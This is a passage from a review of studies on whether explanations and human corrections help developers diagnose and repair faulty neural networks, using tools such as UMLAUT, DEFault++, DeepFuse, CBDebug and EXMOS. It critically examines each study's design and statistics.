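This is stronger evidence than most studies of explanations provide, because there was a control condition, participants edited and ran real code, and Schoop and colleagues didn't count partial fixes. They don't report how accurate the repaired networks were, but most of the repairs must have helped, since the researchers knew what harm each bug did and a version without bugs reached about 77% accuracy. The exception is the bug in the validation data, because fixing it makes the validation score more trustworthy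 but doesn't change what the network learns.

The main limitation is that all six bugs were of kinds that UMLAUT's rules cover, so the study only shows how much the tool helps with such bugs. Participants also knew that each program contained several bugs. To get credit for finding a bug, they had to state its cause, which UMLAUT had already displayed, so the number of bugs fixed is more meaningful than the number found.

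Nearly all of UMLAUT's benefit came from helping participants find bugs. Participants fixed about 83% of the bugs they found without UMLAUT and 89% of those they found with it. Several praised the ready-made code, but it seems to have made little difference to whether they could fix a bug once they had found it. The code may have mattered more for bugs they found only because of UMLAUT, if those were harder to fix.

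The study gives no example of a participant who ignored a correct suggestion or followed a wrong one. Participants using UMLAUT didn't fix every bug, but the study doesn't report which ones they missed or why. One participant worried about relying on the tool too much, feeling less inclined to check parts of the program that UMLAUT hadn't flagged and more compelled to read the whole program when working without it.

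### When the tool names the wrong fault

UMLAUT often gives the wrong diagnosis on real programs. In *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025) ran it on a benchmark of 52 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub. It was 91% accurate at detecting that a program had a fault but only 27% accurate at identifying the category of fault, even though identifying one fault counted as correct when a program had several.

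The researchers compared UMLAUT with their own tool, DEFault, which scored 94% and 63%. They also used their own fault categories, which may have put UMLAUT at a disadvantage. Even so, a user who sees a correct warning that something is wrong could easily trust the incorrect diagnosis that comes with it.

One program in the paper was meant to classify pictures of car crashes as minor, moderate or severe, but its accuracy was about 32%, roughly what guessing would give. It had one output neuron instead of three, the wrong final activation function and the wrong loss. UMLAUT also reported that activation functions were missing, but the program had them on separate lines.

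UMLAUT's standard advice for this fault is to add an activation function, usually ReLU, to the layers themselves. For most layers in this program, that would change nothing, because applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once. In the last layer, it would harm the network by preventing any output below 0.5, because the program's final function, a sigmoid, turns every non-negative number into a value of at least 0.5. A user who tried this and retrained the network would probably notice that it hadn't helped, but would be no closer to finding the real faults.

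Theia, another tool that proposes fixes for faulty programs, has also been tested on a benchmark of bugs. Such benchmarks measure how often a tool is right, but not whether developers follow its advice or notice when it is wrong.

### How DEFault++ diagnoses a transformer

UMLAUT's rules depend on visible symptoms, such as an odd learning rate or a rising loss. Some faults have no such symptoms, especially in transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and uses an operation called attention to combine information from different tokens:

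$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V$$

The network computes a query, a key and a value for each token, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. Multiplying a query by a key gives a score for how relevant one token is to another. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The mask $M$ blocks tokens that the network shouldn't use, such as later words in a sentence it is still generating. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the output is a weighted average of the values.

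*Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* (Jahan, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) describes a real silent fault. To save time, a function in a widely used software library merged the three layers that compute queries, keys and values into a single layer, but it left the old layers in place. When developers trained such a model further, the training updated the old layers, which the network no longer used. Training finished without an error message, but the model's behaviour didn't change.

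Their tool, DEFault++, looks for faults like this in five steps:

1. It measures each component during training, including how widely attention is spread, how similar the queries and keys are, and how much the weights change. Summarising these measurements gives at least 1,600 numbers per training run.
2. Small neural networks compress the numbers for each component into a shorter list. The tool then combines the lists of connected components, because a fault in one component also affects the measurements of the next.
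3. A classifier decides whether the run is faulty.
4. If it is, a second classifier chooses one of up to 12 categories, such as the mask or the query, key and value layers.
5. The tool compares the run with the average faulty run for each possible root cause in that category and picks the closest.

The last step also provides an explanation. For each group of measurements $g$, the tool calculates how much closer the run is to the chosen cause than to the runner-up:

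$$\Delta_g = \lVert h_g-\tilde{\pi}_g\rVert^2-\lVert h_g-\hat{\pi}_g\rVert^2$$

Here $h_g$ is the compressed list for the run, $\hat{\pi}_g$ is the average for the chosen cause, and $\tilde{\pi}_g$ is the average for the runner-up. The tool ignores negative values of $\Delta_g$ and converts the rest to percentages. If $\Delta_g$ is 3 for attention, 1 for weight updates and negative for everything else, the user sees 75% and 25%. For the merged layers, 73% of the score came from two groups, one about the similarity of queries, keys and values and the other about weight updates, which fits the actual fault well.

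Jahan and colleagues trained and tested DEFault++ on 5,556 runs of small transformers, half of them with an artificial fault. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed faults. DEFault++ scored 0.83 to 0.91 for detecting faults and 0.85 to 0.87 for identifying root causes. It did less well on 11 real faults that the researchers reproduced from GitHub. It detected eight and put all eight in the right category, but found the right root cause for only four.

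### Choosing a repair from a partly wrong diagnosis

Jahan and colleagues then asked 21 people with transformer experience to choose repairs for four of these real faults in an online survey. Each participant saw only the logs and other evidence for two of the faults, and also saw DEFault++'s diagnosis for the other two. The diagnosis gave the fault's category, root cause and supporting measurements, but did not suggest a repair. The category was correct in all four scenarios, but the root cause was correct in only one.

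| Location of the fault | Root cause shown | Right repair without diagnosis | Right repair with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | Right | 8 of 12 (67%) | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Position of tokens | Wrong | 4 of 9 (44%) | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Cache of earlier keys and values | Wrong | 7 of 12 (58%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| Type of attention used in each layer | Wrong | 5 of 9 (56%) | 8 of 12 (67%) |
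| All four | | 24 of 42 (57%) | 35 of 42 (83%) |

The overall gain of 26 points is large. The paper includes no significance test, but if all 84 answers were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. This estimate is rough because each person gave four of the answers.

In the three scenarios where the diagnosis gave the wrong root cause, participants chose the right repair 79% of the time with the diagnosis and 53% without it, so a partly wrong diagnosis can still help. In the second scenario, DEFault++ blamed how positions were indexed, but the real problem was how distances between tokens were calculated. The right repair was to recompute those distances from the tokens' true positions. Someone who knew only that the fault involved positions might have recognised this repair as right, particularly if few of the other options mentioned positions. The paper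 doesn't state how many options there were or how similar they were.

The gain was slightly larger in the first scenario than in the third (33 points compared with 31), although Jahan and colleagues write that the largest gains came in the second and third scenarios, where the root cause was wrong. The ranking means little because, with 9 to 12 answers per condition, one person's answer changes a result by 8 to 11 points.

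The results were less encouraging in the fourth scenario. The diagnosis raised accuracy by only 11 points, equivalent to about one more person answering correctly, while average confidence rose from 3.33 to 4.08 on a five-point scale.

The study doesn't show what happens when DEFault++ also gets the category wrong or misses the fault altogether. All four scenarios came from the eight real faults that it had put in the right category. A wrong category might do more harm than a wrong root cause, because it would send the developer to the wrong component.

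Choosing a repair is also much easier than carrying one out. Participants didn't have to think of the repair, find the relevant code, edit it or check that the model worked afterwards. UMLAUT's participants did all of this, though on much simpler programs.

### Tools that leave the change to the user

Two visual systems, explAIner and iNNspector, are also meant to help users improve their models, but they leave more of the reasoning to the user. explAIner combines several explanation methods and is meant to help users understand a model, then diagnose and refine it. In its user study, nine people gave their views on this process, but the study didn't test whether they could improve a model.

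*iNNspector* (Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady, 2024) describes a system that stores the weights, activations and scores of every version of a model. Users can compare whole models or examine single layers and neurons. They can also start a new version from an existing one, but they have to decide what to change themselves.

The paper illustrates this with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. Its compressed values should follow a normal distribution, which includes negative numbers. A histogram shows only positive activations in the layers that control this distribution, and the network diagram shows a ReLU that a developer added by mistake. The developer removes it, retrains the network and gets a better model. This is a good example of visualizations leading to a diagnosis and a repair, but the researchers wrote the scenario, including the developer's actions.

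In the user study, four people worked with models that the researchers had already trained on handwritten digits. With help available, all four completed the first two analysis tasks in 22 to 40 minutes. In an optional third task, they compared the faulty autoencoder with the repaired one. They found the difference between the networks but didn't see much improvement, perhaps because both versions produced blurry images.

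Participants also rated how easy to use, complete, effective and frustrating iNNspector was. The tasks didn't ask them to change or retrain a model, so the study couldn't test whether iNNspector helped them improve one. Spinner and colleagues nevertheless describe the evaluation as "proving its effectiveness and usability". A study of four people without a control group can't prove that a system is effective, though it can reveal usability problems.

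### Does the explanation help, or just the instruction?

UMLAUT's participants received a warning, an explanation, a proposed fix and links together, while the control condition had none of these, so the study can't show which part helped. Participants may have understood the fault better, or they may have just followed the proposed fix. The difference matters for deciding whether explanations help people improve networks, because a proposed fix can work without an explanation.

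A study could separate the two by randomly assigning developers to four groups. For a network that overfits, they might see the following:

| Group | Message |
|---|---|
| Control | None |
| Explanation only | The validation loss is rising while the training loss falls, so the network may be memorising its training images. |
| Instruction only | Add dropout after the last convolutional layer. |
| Both | Both of the above |

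All four groups would edit and retrain the network, and the researchers would compare the final models on fresh test data. The difference between the last two groups would show what an explanation adds for someone who already has an instruction.

Overfitting suits this test because it has several possible remedies. Many of UMLAUT's planted bugs would suit it less well because explaining the bug makes the fix obvious. For example, someone told that a dropout rate of 0.8 is too high knows to lower it.

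The DEFault++ study has a similar problem, even though the tool doesn't propose repairs. Participants saw the name of the faulty component together with the measurements behind the diagnosis. The name alone might have been enough for them to pick the right repair. Showing some participants only the name would test whether the measurements helped.

Such a study should also include wrong instructions. If a tool's instructions were always right, a program could carry them out automatically and developers wouldn't need to understand them. An explanation may be more useful when the tool is sometimes wrong, because it gives the developer something to check. In the car-crash example, a user who read that activation functions were missing could look at the code and see that they were there. To show that explanations help in this way, the study would have to find that developers who see them reject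 more of the wrong instructions without also rejecting more of the right ones.

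## When people correct a model's explanations, does the model get better?

Models usually get better after people correct their explanations, but much of the gain comes from retraining, and deleting concepts without retraining can make a model worse. In the study with the most detailed results, accuracy rose by about 35 points, but ordinary fine-tuning (training an existing network further) accounted for 31 of them without any human corrections.

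In these studies, real people made the corrections, unlike in the experiments with simulated feedback. Few of the studies show how much those people contributed, because that requires comparing their corrections with automatic or random ones.

### Twelve developers and a green star

Sun, Gao and colleagues (2023) interviewed engineers, then designed and tested DeepFuse, a system for correcting saliency maps, in *Designing a Direct Feedback Loop between Humans and Convolutional Neural Networks*. All 12 participants in the test built image networks. Half were academic researchers and half worked in industry, and eight had already used saliency maps to try to improve a model.

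They worked on a network that classified the person in a photograph as a man or a woman. The researchers had planted a fault by adding a green star to the corner of a third of the training photographs of men (167 images). In the 500 validation images and 500 test images, the researchers put the star on every image of a woman and no image of a man. The network was 74% accurate on ordinary images but only 43.8% accurate on the validation images, where it misclassified 77.6% of the women.

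Participants used DeepFuse on two consecutive days:

1. DeepFuse made a Grad-CAM map for each validation image. A separate network identified the objects in the highlighted area, such as a person, a tie or a bicycle.
2. The participant marked which types of object were relevant, in this case "person". DeepFuse then sorted the maps into reasonable and unreasonable ones, and the participant could overrule it for a single image or a whole group.
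3. For each unreasonable map, DeepFuse suggested an outline of the relevant area. The participant confirmed the outline or drew a new one.
4. Overnight, the researchers fine-tuned the network with the prediction loss and an explanation loss based on the outlines. They also fine-tuned a copy with the prediction loss alone.
5. The next day, the participant compared the networks' accuracy and maps. One display counted how many right and wrong answers came with reasonable maps, and how many with unreasonable ones.

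| Results on the test images | Original network | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with corrections (average of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 79.0% | 82.95% |
| Overlap between the map and the person | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Maps counted as reasonable | 51.8% | 79.4% | 89.55% |

The overlap is the area that the map and the person both highlight, divided by the total area that either highlights, so 1 would be a perfect match. Every participant's network did better on all three measures than one with ordinary fine-tuning. But the number of wrong answers with a reasonable map stayed about the same, and one participant noticed that some maps had moved from the right area to the wrong one.

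### How much did the developers add?

The corrections added about 4 points to what ordinary fine-tuning achieved, or roughly 20 of the 500 test images. Sun and colleagues report that this difference is highly significant (p < 0.00001), but the results suggest that they had only one baseline network and counted its score 12 times. If the corrections made no difference and the 12 corrected networks and the baseline varied only by luck, the baseline would have a 1 in 13 chance (about 8%) of finishing last. Fine-tuning the baseline from several random starts would have given a fairer comparison.

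A bigger problem is that every woman in the test images had a star and no man did, so a network that had learned "a star means a woman" would score 100%. The fine-tuned networks may have learned something like this. Participants outlined people in the validation images, which had the same pattern of stars, and the fine-tuning probably used those images. That would explain why ordinary fine-tuning helped so much, even though more training on the original images would have strengthened the link between stars and men. It would also explain why both fine-tuned versions scored higher than the 74% the original network scored on images without stars.

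The better maps are some evidence against this explanation, since the map of a network that relied on the star should highlight the corner. But the experiments with explanation losses showed that a network can learn to produce a better map while still using the cue. Testing the networks on images without stars, or with stars on random people, would show whether the corrections removed the fault or just reversed it.

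It's also unclear how much the participants' judgement mattered. They spent an average of 25 minutes on the first day's task, or about three seconds for each of the 500 images. At that speed, they must have accepted most of DeepFuse's suggestions. A program could have selected "person" and accepted every suggested outline, and the paper doesn't report how well a network corrected this way would have performed. If it also reached 83%, the improvement would be due to the object detector and the explanation loss.

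The study made several steps easier than in normal work. The researchers selected people who already understood that a network can rely on the wrong part of an image, and discussed the problem with them beforehand. Participants didn't have to decide whether the network needed changing, choose a method or carry out the retraining. Still, all 12 recognised the effect of the stars from the maps and the comparison of right and wrong answers, which is encouraging for diagnosis.

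Participants rated DeepFuse highly on scales from 1 to 7. Their rating of its ability to improve a model averaged 6.08, and their agreement that adjusting saliency maps can be effective in building future models averaged 6.42. The rating was lower, at 5.5, when they compared DeepFuse with their current practice for improving a model, and two of them thought it was less effective. These ratings measure participants' confidence after they saw accuracy rise from under 50% to over 80%, and most of that rise would have happened without their corrections.

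*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) reports that people who gave more interactive feedback on an object-detection system judged it more negatively. Other studies found the opposite, possibly because their participants were adapting a system to their own preferences rather than correcting clear mistakes.

### Deleting a concept from a model

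Users can correct a concept bottleneck model directly. Its last step multiplies each concept's score by a weight and adds up the results. If a dog classifier gives a large weight to "snow", the user can set that weight to zero, and the snow score will no longer affect the model's predictions.

Most networks have no concept scores to edit. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe how to add them to a network that is already trained. They find a direction $c_i$ in the network's activations for each concept, either as in TCAV or from a text description. The score for concept $i$ in image $x$ and the score for a class are then

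$$s_i(x) = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_i}{\lVert c_i\rVert^2} \qquad\qquad \text{class score} = \sum_i w_i\,s_i(x) + b$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's activations for the image, $w_i$ is the weight of concept $i$ for that class, and $b$ is a constant. Only the weights and the constant need training, so the method takes much less computation than training a new network.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also ran a study in which users edited these models. They report significant performance gains, even though the users had no data from the setting where the model would be used and didn't retrain it. This is a strong advantage of the method, because many alternatives need new photographs or hours of computing.

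But converting the network can reduce its accuracy before the user makes any edits. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, accuracy fell from 70.1% to 52.0%. The loss was much smaller for a skin-lesion classifier with only eight medical concepts. Its score fell from 0.963 to 0.947 on a measure where 1 means it ranks every malignant lesion above every benign one. The user therefore ends up with a better model than the original only if the edits gain more than the conversion lost.

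A hybrid version recovers most of the lost accuracy (68.0% on CIFAR-100) by adding a second predictor that uses the network's activations directly. This makes an edit less certain to work, because the second predictor doesn't use the concept weights and may still respond to snow after the user has set the weight for "snow" to zero.

### Why removal can make a model worse

*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) found that deleting concepts can do harm. Six computer science graduate students each marked misleading concepts in four models. Two were post-hoc concept bottleneck models, whose concepts are words, and the other two used PIP-Net, whose concepts are sets of similar image patches.

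One dataset, Waterbirds, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. In the training images, 95% of the birds are on the matching background. The other, MetaShift, contains pictures of cats and dogs, and the misleading cue is whether the picture was taken indoors or outdoors. Enouen and Galhotra measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the combination of animal and setting that the model classifies worst. A model that relies on the background can have high average accuracy but do very badly on, for example, waterbirds on land.

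| Worst-group accuracy | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc model, Waterbirds | Post-hoc model, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts removed | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| Concepts removed, ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| Concepts removed, CBDebug retraining | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Removing the concepts helped PIP-Net slightly but lowered worst-group accuracy by 11 to 12 points in the post-hoc models. Enouen and Galhotra suggest that the post-hoc models did worse because they used only 10 to 30 concepts, compared with 100 to 200 in PIP-Net, so fewer remained for making predictions.

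A small example shows how a correct objection can do damage. Suppose a model calls a bird a waterbird when this score is positive:

$$\text{score} = 1\times\text{seabird beak} + 3\times\text{water} - 2$$

Each concept is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and only waterbirds have a seabird beak. The user rightly removes "water".

| Bird and background | Original score | "Water" removed | Constant retrained to −0.5 |
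|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2 (right) | −1 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) |
| Waterbird on land | −1 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) | 0.5 (right) |
| Landbird on water | 1 (wrong) | −2 (right) | −0.5 (right) |
| Landbird on land | −2 (right) | −2 (right) | −0.5 (right) |

After the removal, the model classifies every bird as a landbird. The beak is a perfect cue, but its weight is too small to overcome the constant, which the model learned when the water score was still available. The user has identified the right fault, but the model also needs retraining.

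Ordinary retraining can teach the model the misleading pattern again, because the training images still contain it. The original Waterbirds model used "beach", "harbor" and "lake" to recognise waterbirds. After the students' removals and ordinary retraining, one of its main concepts for waterbirds was "water".

### Using a correction to change the training data

CBDebug, Enouen and Galhotra's retraining method, uses the removed concepts to change how much each training image counts:

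1. It scores every training image for the removed concepts, such as "lake".
2. It pairs these scores with the correct labels, then makes a second set of pairs with the labels shuffled. Shuffling breaks the link between the background and the type of bird.
3. It trains a classifier to estimate the probability $\eta$ that a pair comes from the shuffled set.
4. It gives each image a weight of $u = \eta/(1-\eta)$. A waterbird with no water in the picture is rare in the real data but more common in the shuffled data. If $\eta$ is 0.875, the image gets a weight of 7.
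5. It blends images of the removed concepts into some of the low-weight images, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water. It then retrains the model.

One participant's corrections produced average weights of 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 2.9 for landbirds on water, but only 0.6 for waterbirds on water and 1.1 for landbirds on land. The table shows how these weights change the data.

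| Waterbirds as a share of all birds | Before weighting | After weighting |
|---|---|---|
| On water | 85% | 54% |
| On land | 2% | 9% |

The background still predicts the type of bird, but much less reliably. This may be partly why the method also alters images.

CBDebug raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, by 4.8 to 26.1 points, but Enouen and Galhotra warn that the results vary a lot. For the post-hoc Waterbirds model, the standard deviation across the six sessions was 16.2 points, so some students' corrections led to much better models than others'.

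### Did the students do better than a program?

Enouen and Galhotra also had GPT-3.5, an older language model, decide which concepts to remove from the post-hoc models. For each concept, they gave GPT-3.5 a short description of the task and asked whether the concept was a physical attribute of the object or only something that might occur with it.

| Worst-group accuracy, post-hoc models | Waterbirds, students | Waterbirds, GPT-3.5 | MetaShift, students | MetaShift, GPT-3.5 |
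|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts removed | 13.9% | 2.5% | 73.9% | 79.6% |
| Concepts removed, ordinary retraining | 33.2% | 38.0% | 84.4% | 83.0% |
| Concepts removed, CBDebug retraining | 51.9% | 58.3% | 89.3% | 87.5% |

With CBDebug, GPT-3.5's corrections worked better on Waterbirds and the students' worked slightly better on MetaShift. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs, so there is no sign that the students' judgement was better. This is unsurprising, because people can tell that a lake isn't part of a bird without studying the model. A person may add more when the task requires expert knowledge, such as deciding whether a mark on an X-ray is a symptom.

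Other programs use no feedback about concepts. They infer from the course of training which images contradict a misleading cue, and give those images more weight. Enouen and Galhotra tested two of these programs. With PIP-Net, the better one had a worst-group accuracy of 75.4% on Waterbirds and 56.0% on MetaShift, compared with 79.4% and 57.3% for CBDebug with the students' corrections. The corrections therefore seem to have helped on Waterbirds, but the advantage on MetaShift is too small to mean much.

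The study has no comparison with removing concepts at random. This comparison would be useful for the post-hoc models, because the students often disagreed about which concepts to remove. Average agreement for these models was 51.4% on Waterbirds and 44.8% on MetaShift, compared with 97.9% and 82.4% for PIP-Net. If people can disagree this much and still improve the model, it may be enough to remove a few of the most influential background concepts.

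The students also had an easier task than a developer would. The instructions said the models relied on misleading cues and gave the example of a wolf classifier that had learned to recognise snow. The researchers had also added some potentially misleading concepts to the lists for the post-hoc models. The study therefore tests what happens after people are told to look for this kind of fault, which most users in the earlier experiments didn't suspect.

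The automatic corrections also had a drawback that human corrections could share. On CelebA, a dataset of faces, the model had to distinguish blonde from dark hair and was relying partly on the person's sex. CBDebug with GPT-3.5's corrections raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%. Many developers would accept that tradeoff, but someone who looked only at average accuracy would conclude that the corrections made the model worse.

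### Switching off features in a text classifier

People can also correct features that a network has learned without anyone naming them. In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) did this with convolutional networks that classify text. Each network had 30 features, each responding to certain phrases of two to four words. FIND shows a feature as a word cloud, in which phrases that activate it more strongly are larger.

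For example, one cloud contained "love love", "love my" and "loves his". In a network that judges whether reviews are positive or negative, this feature should count towards "positive", not "negative". In a network that sorts reviews by type of product, the feature is probably useless, because people love all sorts of products.

To switch off a feature, FIND multiplies its weights by zero:

$$p = \text{softmax}\big((W \odot Q)f + b\big)$$

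Here $f$ contains the 30 feature values, $W$ contains their weights for each class, and $b$ contains a constant for each class. $Q$ is a grid of ones and zeros with the same shape as $W$, and $\odot$ means multiplying them cell by cell. Switching off a feature sets its column of $Q$ to zeros. The researchers then fine-tune the remaining last-layer weights on the original training data. This avoids the problem in the waterbird example, where the other weights no longer suited the model.

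The corrections came from online workers who needed no knowledge of neural networks. Ten workers answered each question, and the researchers combined their answers. In the first experiment, workers said whether a word cloud fitted one of the classes. A feature's score ranged from −2, if the answer contradicted how the network used the feature, to 2, if it matched. The researchers sorted the features into the best, middle and worst ten, and compared networks with different groups switched off.

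This is a good test of human judgement because each group has ten features, so the groups are meant to differ only in how the workers rated them. If the ratings are informative, the network's performance should drop most when the ten highest-rated features are switched off and least when the ten lowest-rated are.

Two more experiments covered biased training data and test data that differed from the training data, such as music reviews for a network trained on clothing reviews. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues conclude that people can improve the networks in both cases. This supports using human corrections on deep networks, but the corrections combined the answers of ten people. One developer looking at the same word clouds would probably make more mistakes.

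The method also depends on each feature having a single clear purpose. If a feature responds to both useful and misleading phrases, switching it off removes both responses. This is easy to check in a network with only 30 features, but large language models have far more.

### Healthcare workers who changed the training data

Participants had much more control in *EXMOS* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024). They decided what to change, retrained the model and could undo the change if it didn't help. But the model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, rather than a deep neural network. It predicted diabetes from eight measurements, such as glucose level and blood pressure, using the records of 768 women. The researchers had also tried deep networks, but the random forest worked better on this data.

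In the main study, 70 people with healthcare experience had 15 minutes to make the model as accurate as possible. They could remove measurements or exclude patients outside a chosen range, for example those over 80. They could also select problems in the data, such as extreme values, from a list and have the system correct them.

Each participant saw one of three dashboards. The first explained the training data, including its distribution and quality. The second explained the model by showing its most important measurements and decision rules. The third combined both.

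| Dashboard | Participants who raised accuracy | Manual changes that raised accuracy | Automatic corrections that raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 59.25% | 64% | 43% |
| Model | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 88.8% | 75% | 59% |

People with the combined dashboard ended up with significantly more accurate models than either other group (p = 0.004 and p = 0.001). Manual changes were more successful than automatic corrections in every group, which suggests the participants' knowledge was useful. But participants chose when to use each method, so they may have used the two in different situations.

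Between 25% and 54% of manual changes and between 41% and 66% of automatic corrections failed to raise accuracy above its starting level. The paper doesn't separate changes that made the model worse from those that had no effect. Participants could undo a bad change by going back to their best version.

The advantage of the combined dashboard may be partly due to who finished the study. The researchers randomly assigned 92 people to the three dashboards and excluded 22 who didn't complete the task or the questionnaire. That left 18 in the combined group, compared with 25 and 27 in the others. Participants also found the combined dashboard significantly more work, so less able or less motivated people may have given up.

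The percentages in the table correspond to 16 people with the combined dashboard, 16 with the data dashboard and 10 with the model dashboard. If each group started with about 31 people, the combined and data dashboards had about the same success rate, but this is a rough check because the paper doesn't give the starting sizes. The paper also seems to have swapped some of its figures. It lists 25 people in the data group and 27 in the model group, but the data group's 59.25% fits 16 of 27 people, and the model group's 40% fits 10 of 25.

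A more basic problem is that the study measured success with the same test scores participants used to choose their models. Participants could see the model's accuracy on the test data after every change, and the researchers told them to keep the version with the highest score. Someone who tried ten random settings and kept the best might well have beaten the original 80% by luck, so the gains don't show that the models improved.

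The study also had no group without explanations, so the results can only show that some explanations worked better than others.

Although one group was more successful, the groups didn't differ significantly in trust, in how well people thought they understood the system, or in their scores on a test of understanding. *Lessons Learned from EXMOS User Studies* (Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues, 2023) describes the combined dashboard as the most effective for fostering trust and improving understanding, but the figures from the main study don't support that claim.

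Bhattacharya and colleagues also interviewed 30 other healthcare workers, ten for each dashboard. Six of the ten with the model dashboard worried that a wrong setting would lead to poor predictions, and some wanted colleagues to approve changes first. Another participant saw that a change had raised accuracy but said, "I don't understand why the accuracy is higher". The accuracy figure was a better guide to the change for that participant than the explanation was. Accuracy would have been much less helpful for a fault like the green star if the test images had contained the same misleading pattern as the training images.

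## Do explanations make people more confident without making them more often right?

Explanations can make people more confident without making them more often right, but they don't always. Data scientists have felt sure about charts they misread. People who could redirect a network's attention felt surer of their judgement but judged the network less well than people who saw other explanations. In a randomised trial with 1,058 people, however, neither good nor meaningless saliency maps clearly changed how closely people followed a network's predictions.

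### Trust, reliance and accuracy

Researchers use "trust" for several measures, and one can rise while another falls. Stated trust is what people report on a questionnaire. Reliance is how far their decisions follow the model's output. Accuracy in judging the model is how often they are right about it, for example about whether a prediction is correct.

Suppose a developer checks 100 predictions, of which 80 are right, and decides which ones to accept. The figures are invented.

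| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions accepted | 70 of 80 | 78 of 80 |
| Wrong predictions accepted | 6 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Reliance (all predictions accepted) | 76% | 94% |
| Accuracy (right ones accepted, wrong ones rejected) | 84% | 82% |
| Average stated confidence in each decision | 80% | 95% |

Reliance and confidence rose sharply, while the developer's judgement got slightly worse. Researchers who measured only reliance might conclude that the explanations had built trust.

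Overconfidence is the gap between stated confidence and accuracy:

$$O = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - r_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the person's confidence in decision $i$, from 0 to 1, and $r_i$ is 1 if the decision was right and 0 if wrong. The developer goes from slight underconfidence (−0.04) to overconfidence (0.13). Most studies ask for ratings from 1 to 7 instead of percentages, so they can only show whether confidence and accuracy rise and fall together.

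### Data scientists and the spike at age 38

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) tested how well data scientists used two popular interpretability tools. One tool displays a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each input, so the charts show exactly how the model works. The other uses SHAP to explain a model made of many decision trees. Both models, neither of them a deep network, used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

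The researchers planted problems in the data. For example, in 10% of high earners' records, they replaced the age with the average, 38, as a developer might to fill in missing values. The model learned to associate that age with a high income, which produced a spike in the age chart.

Eleven data scientists at a large technology company explored one of the models and answered questions about it. They noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. Four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that the data contained three names for the same type of employer. Yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The spike in the chart revealed a fault, but one participant took it for a fact about incomes and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

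They were more cautious about one task, suggesting improvements to the model after seeing explanations of 20 misclassified records. Eight of the 11 recognised that they couldn't do this effectively, and it was the only question with an average confidence below 5.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts in which the researchers had rearranged the input names so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less confident in the explanations and no less willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two-thirds rated the model as ready for deployment. Depending on the chart, only 1.9% to 5.6% could accurately describe what its scores meant.

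Survey participants who were more confident in their understanding also did better at reading values off the charts, with a correlation of 0.49 (1 would be a perfect match), so the survey doesn't show that their confidence was baseless. More experienced participants were less confident that the explanations were reasonable. The paper calls this relationship strong, but the correlation is only −0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

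Every participant used one of the tools, so neither part of the study can show whether the charts caused the confidence. People may be just as confident when they look at a table of error rates.

### Better answers without ready-made charts

In *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) included that comparison. They gave 119 machine-learning practitioners a version of the same census data and five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model. One group had no ready-made explanations, though its members could write code to produce their own. The other groups had static charts or an interactive dashboard.

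| | Average time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No ready-made explanations | 19.7 minutes | 59.2% |
| GAM charts | 3.9 minutes | 44.2% |
| SHAP charts | 4.6 minutes | 42.4% |
| Explanation Dashboard (interactive) | 3.3 minutes | 40.9% |
| What-If Tool (interactive) | 4.6 minutes | 41.7% |

All four groups with tools were significantly less accurate than the group without them. Their scores are even less impressive than they look, because two of the five options for each question counted as correct, so random guessing would average 40%. The group without tools was also less confident in its answers.

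The test's design may explain part of the gap. Each question had a wrong option that the researchers wrote to look right to someone reading the charts. On at least one question, the group without tools saw the relevant chart only if they opened a hint, so fewer of them may have chosen the wrong option.

Participants without charts also spent about 15 minutes longer on the questions. The researchers argue that the charts caused the others to hurry, because people tend to settle for an answer that seems good enough. This is plausible, since participants decided for themselves how long to take. Requiring everyone to spend the same amount of time would show whether the charts lower accuracy even when people don't rush.

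The researchers had expected the interactive tools to make people think more carefully. Participants found these tools more effort to use than the static charts and used more hints, but their answers were no more accurate.

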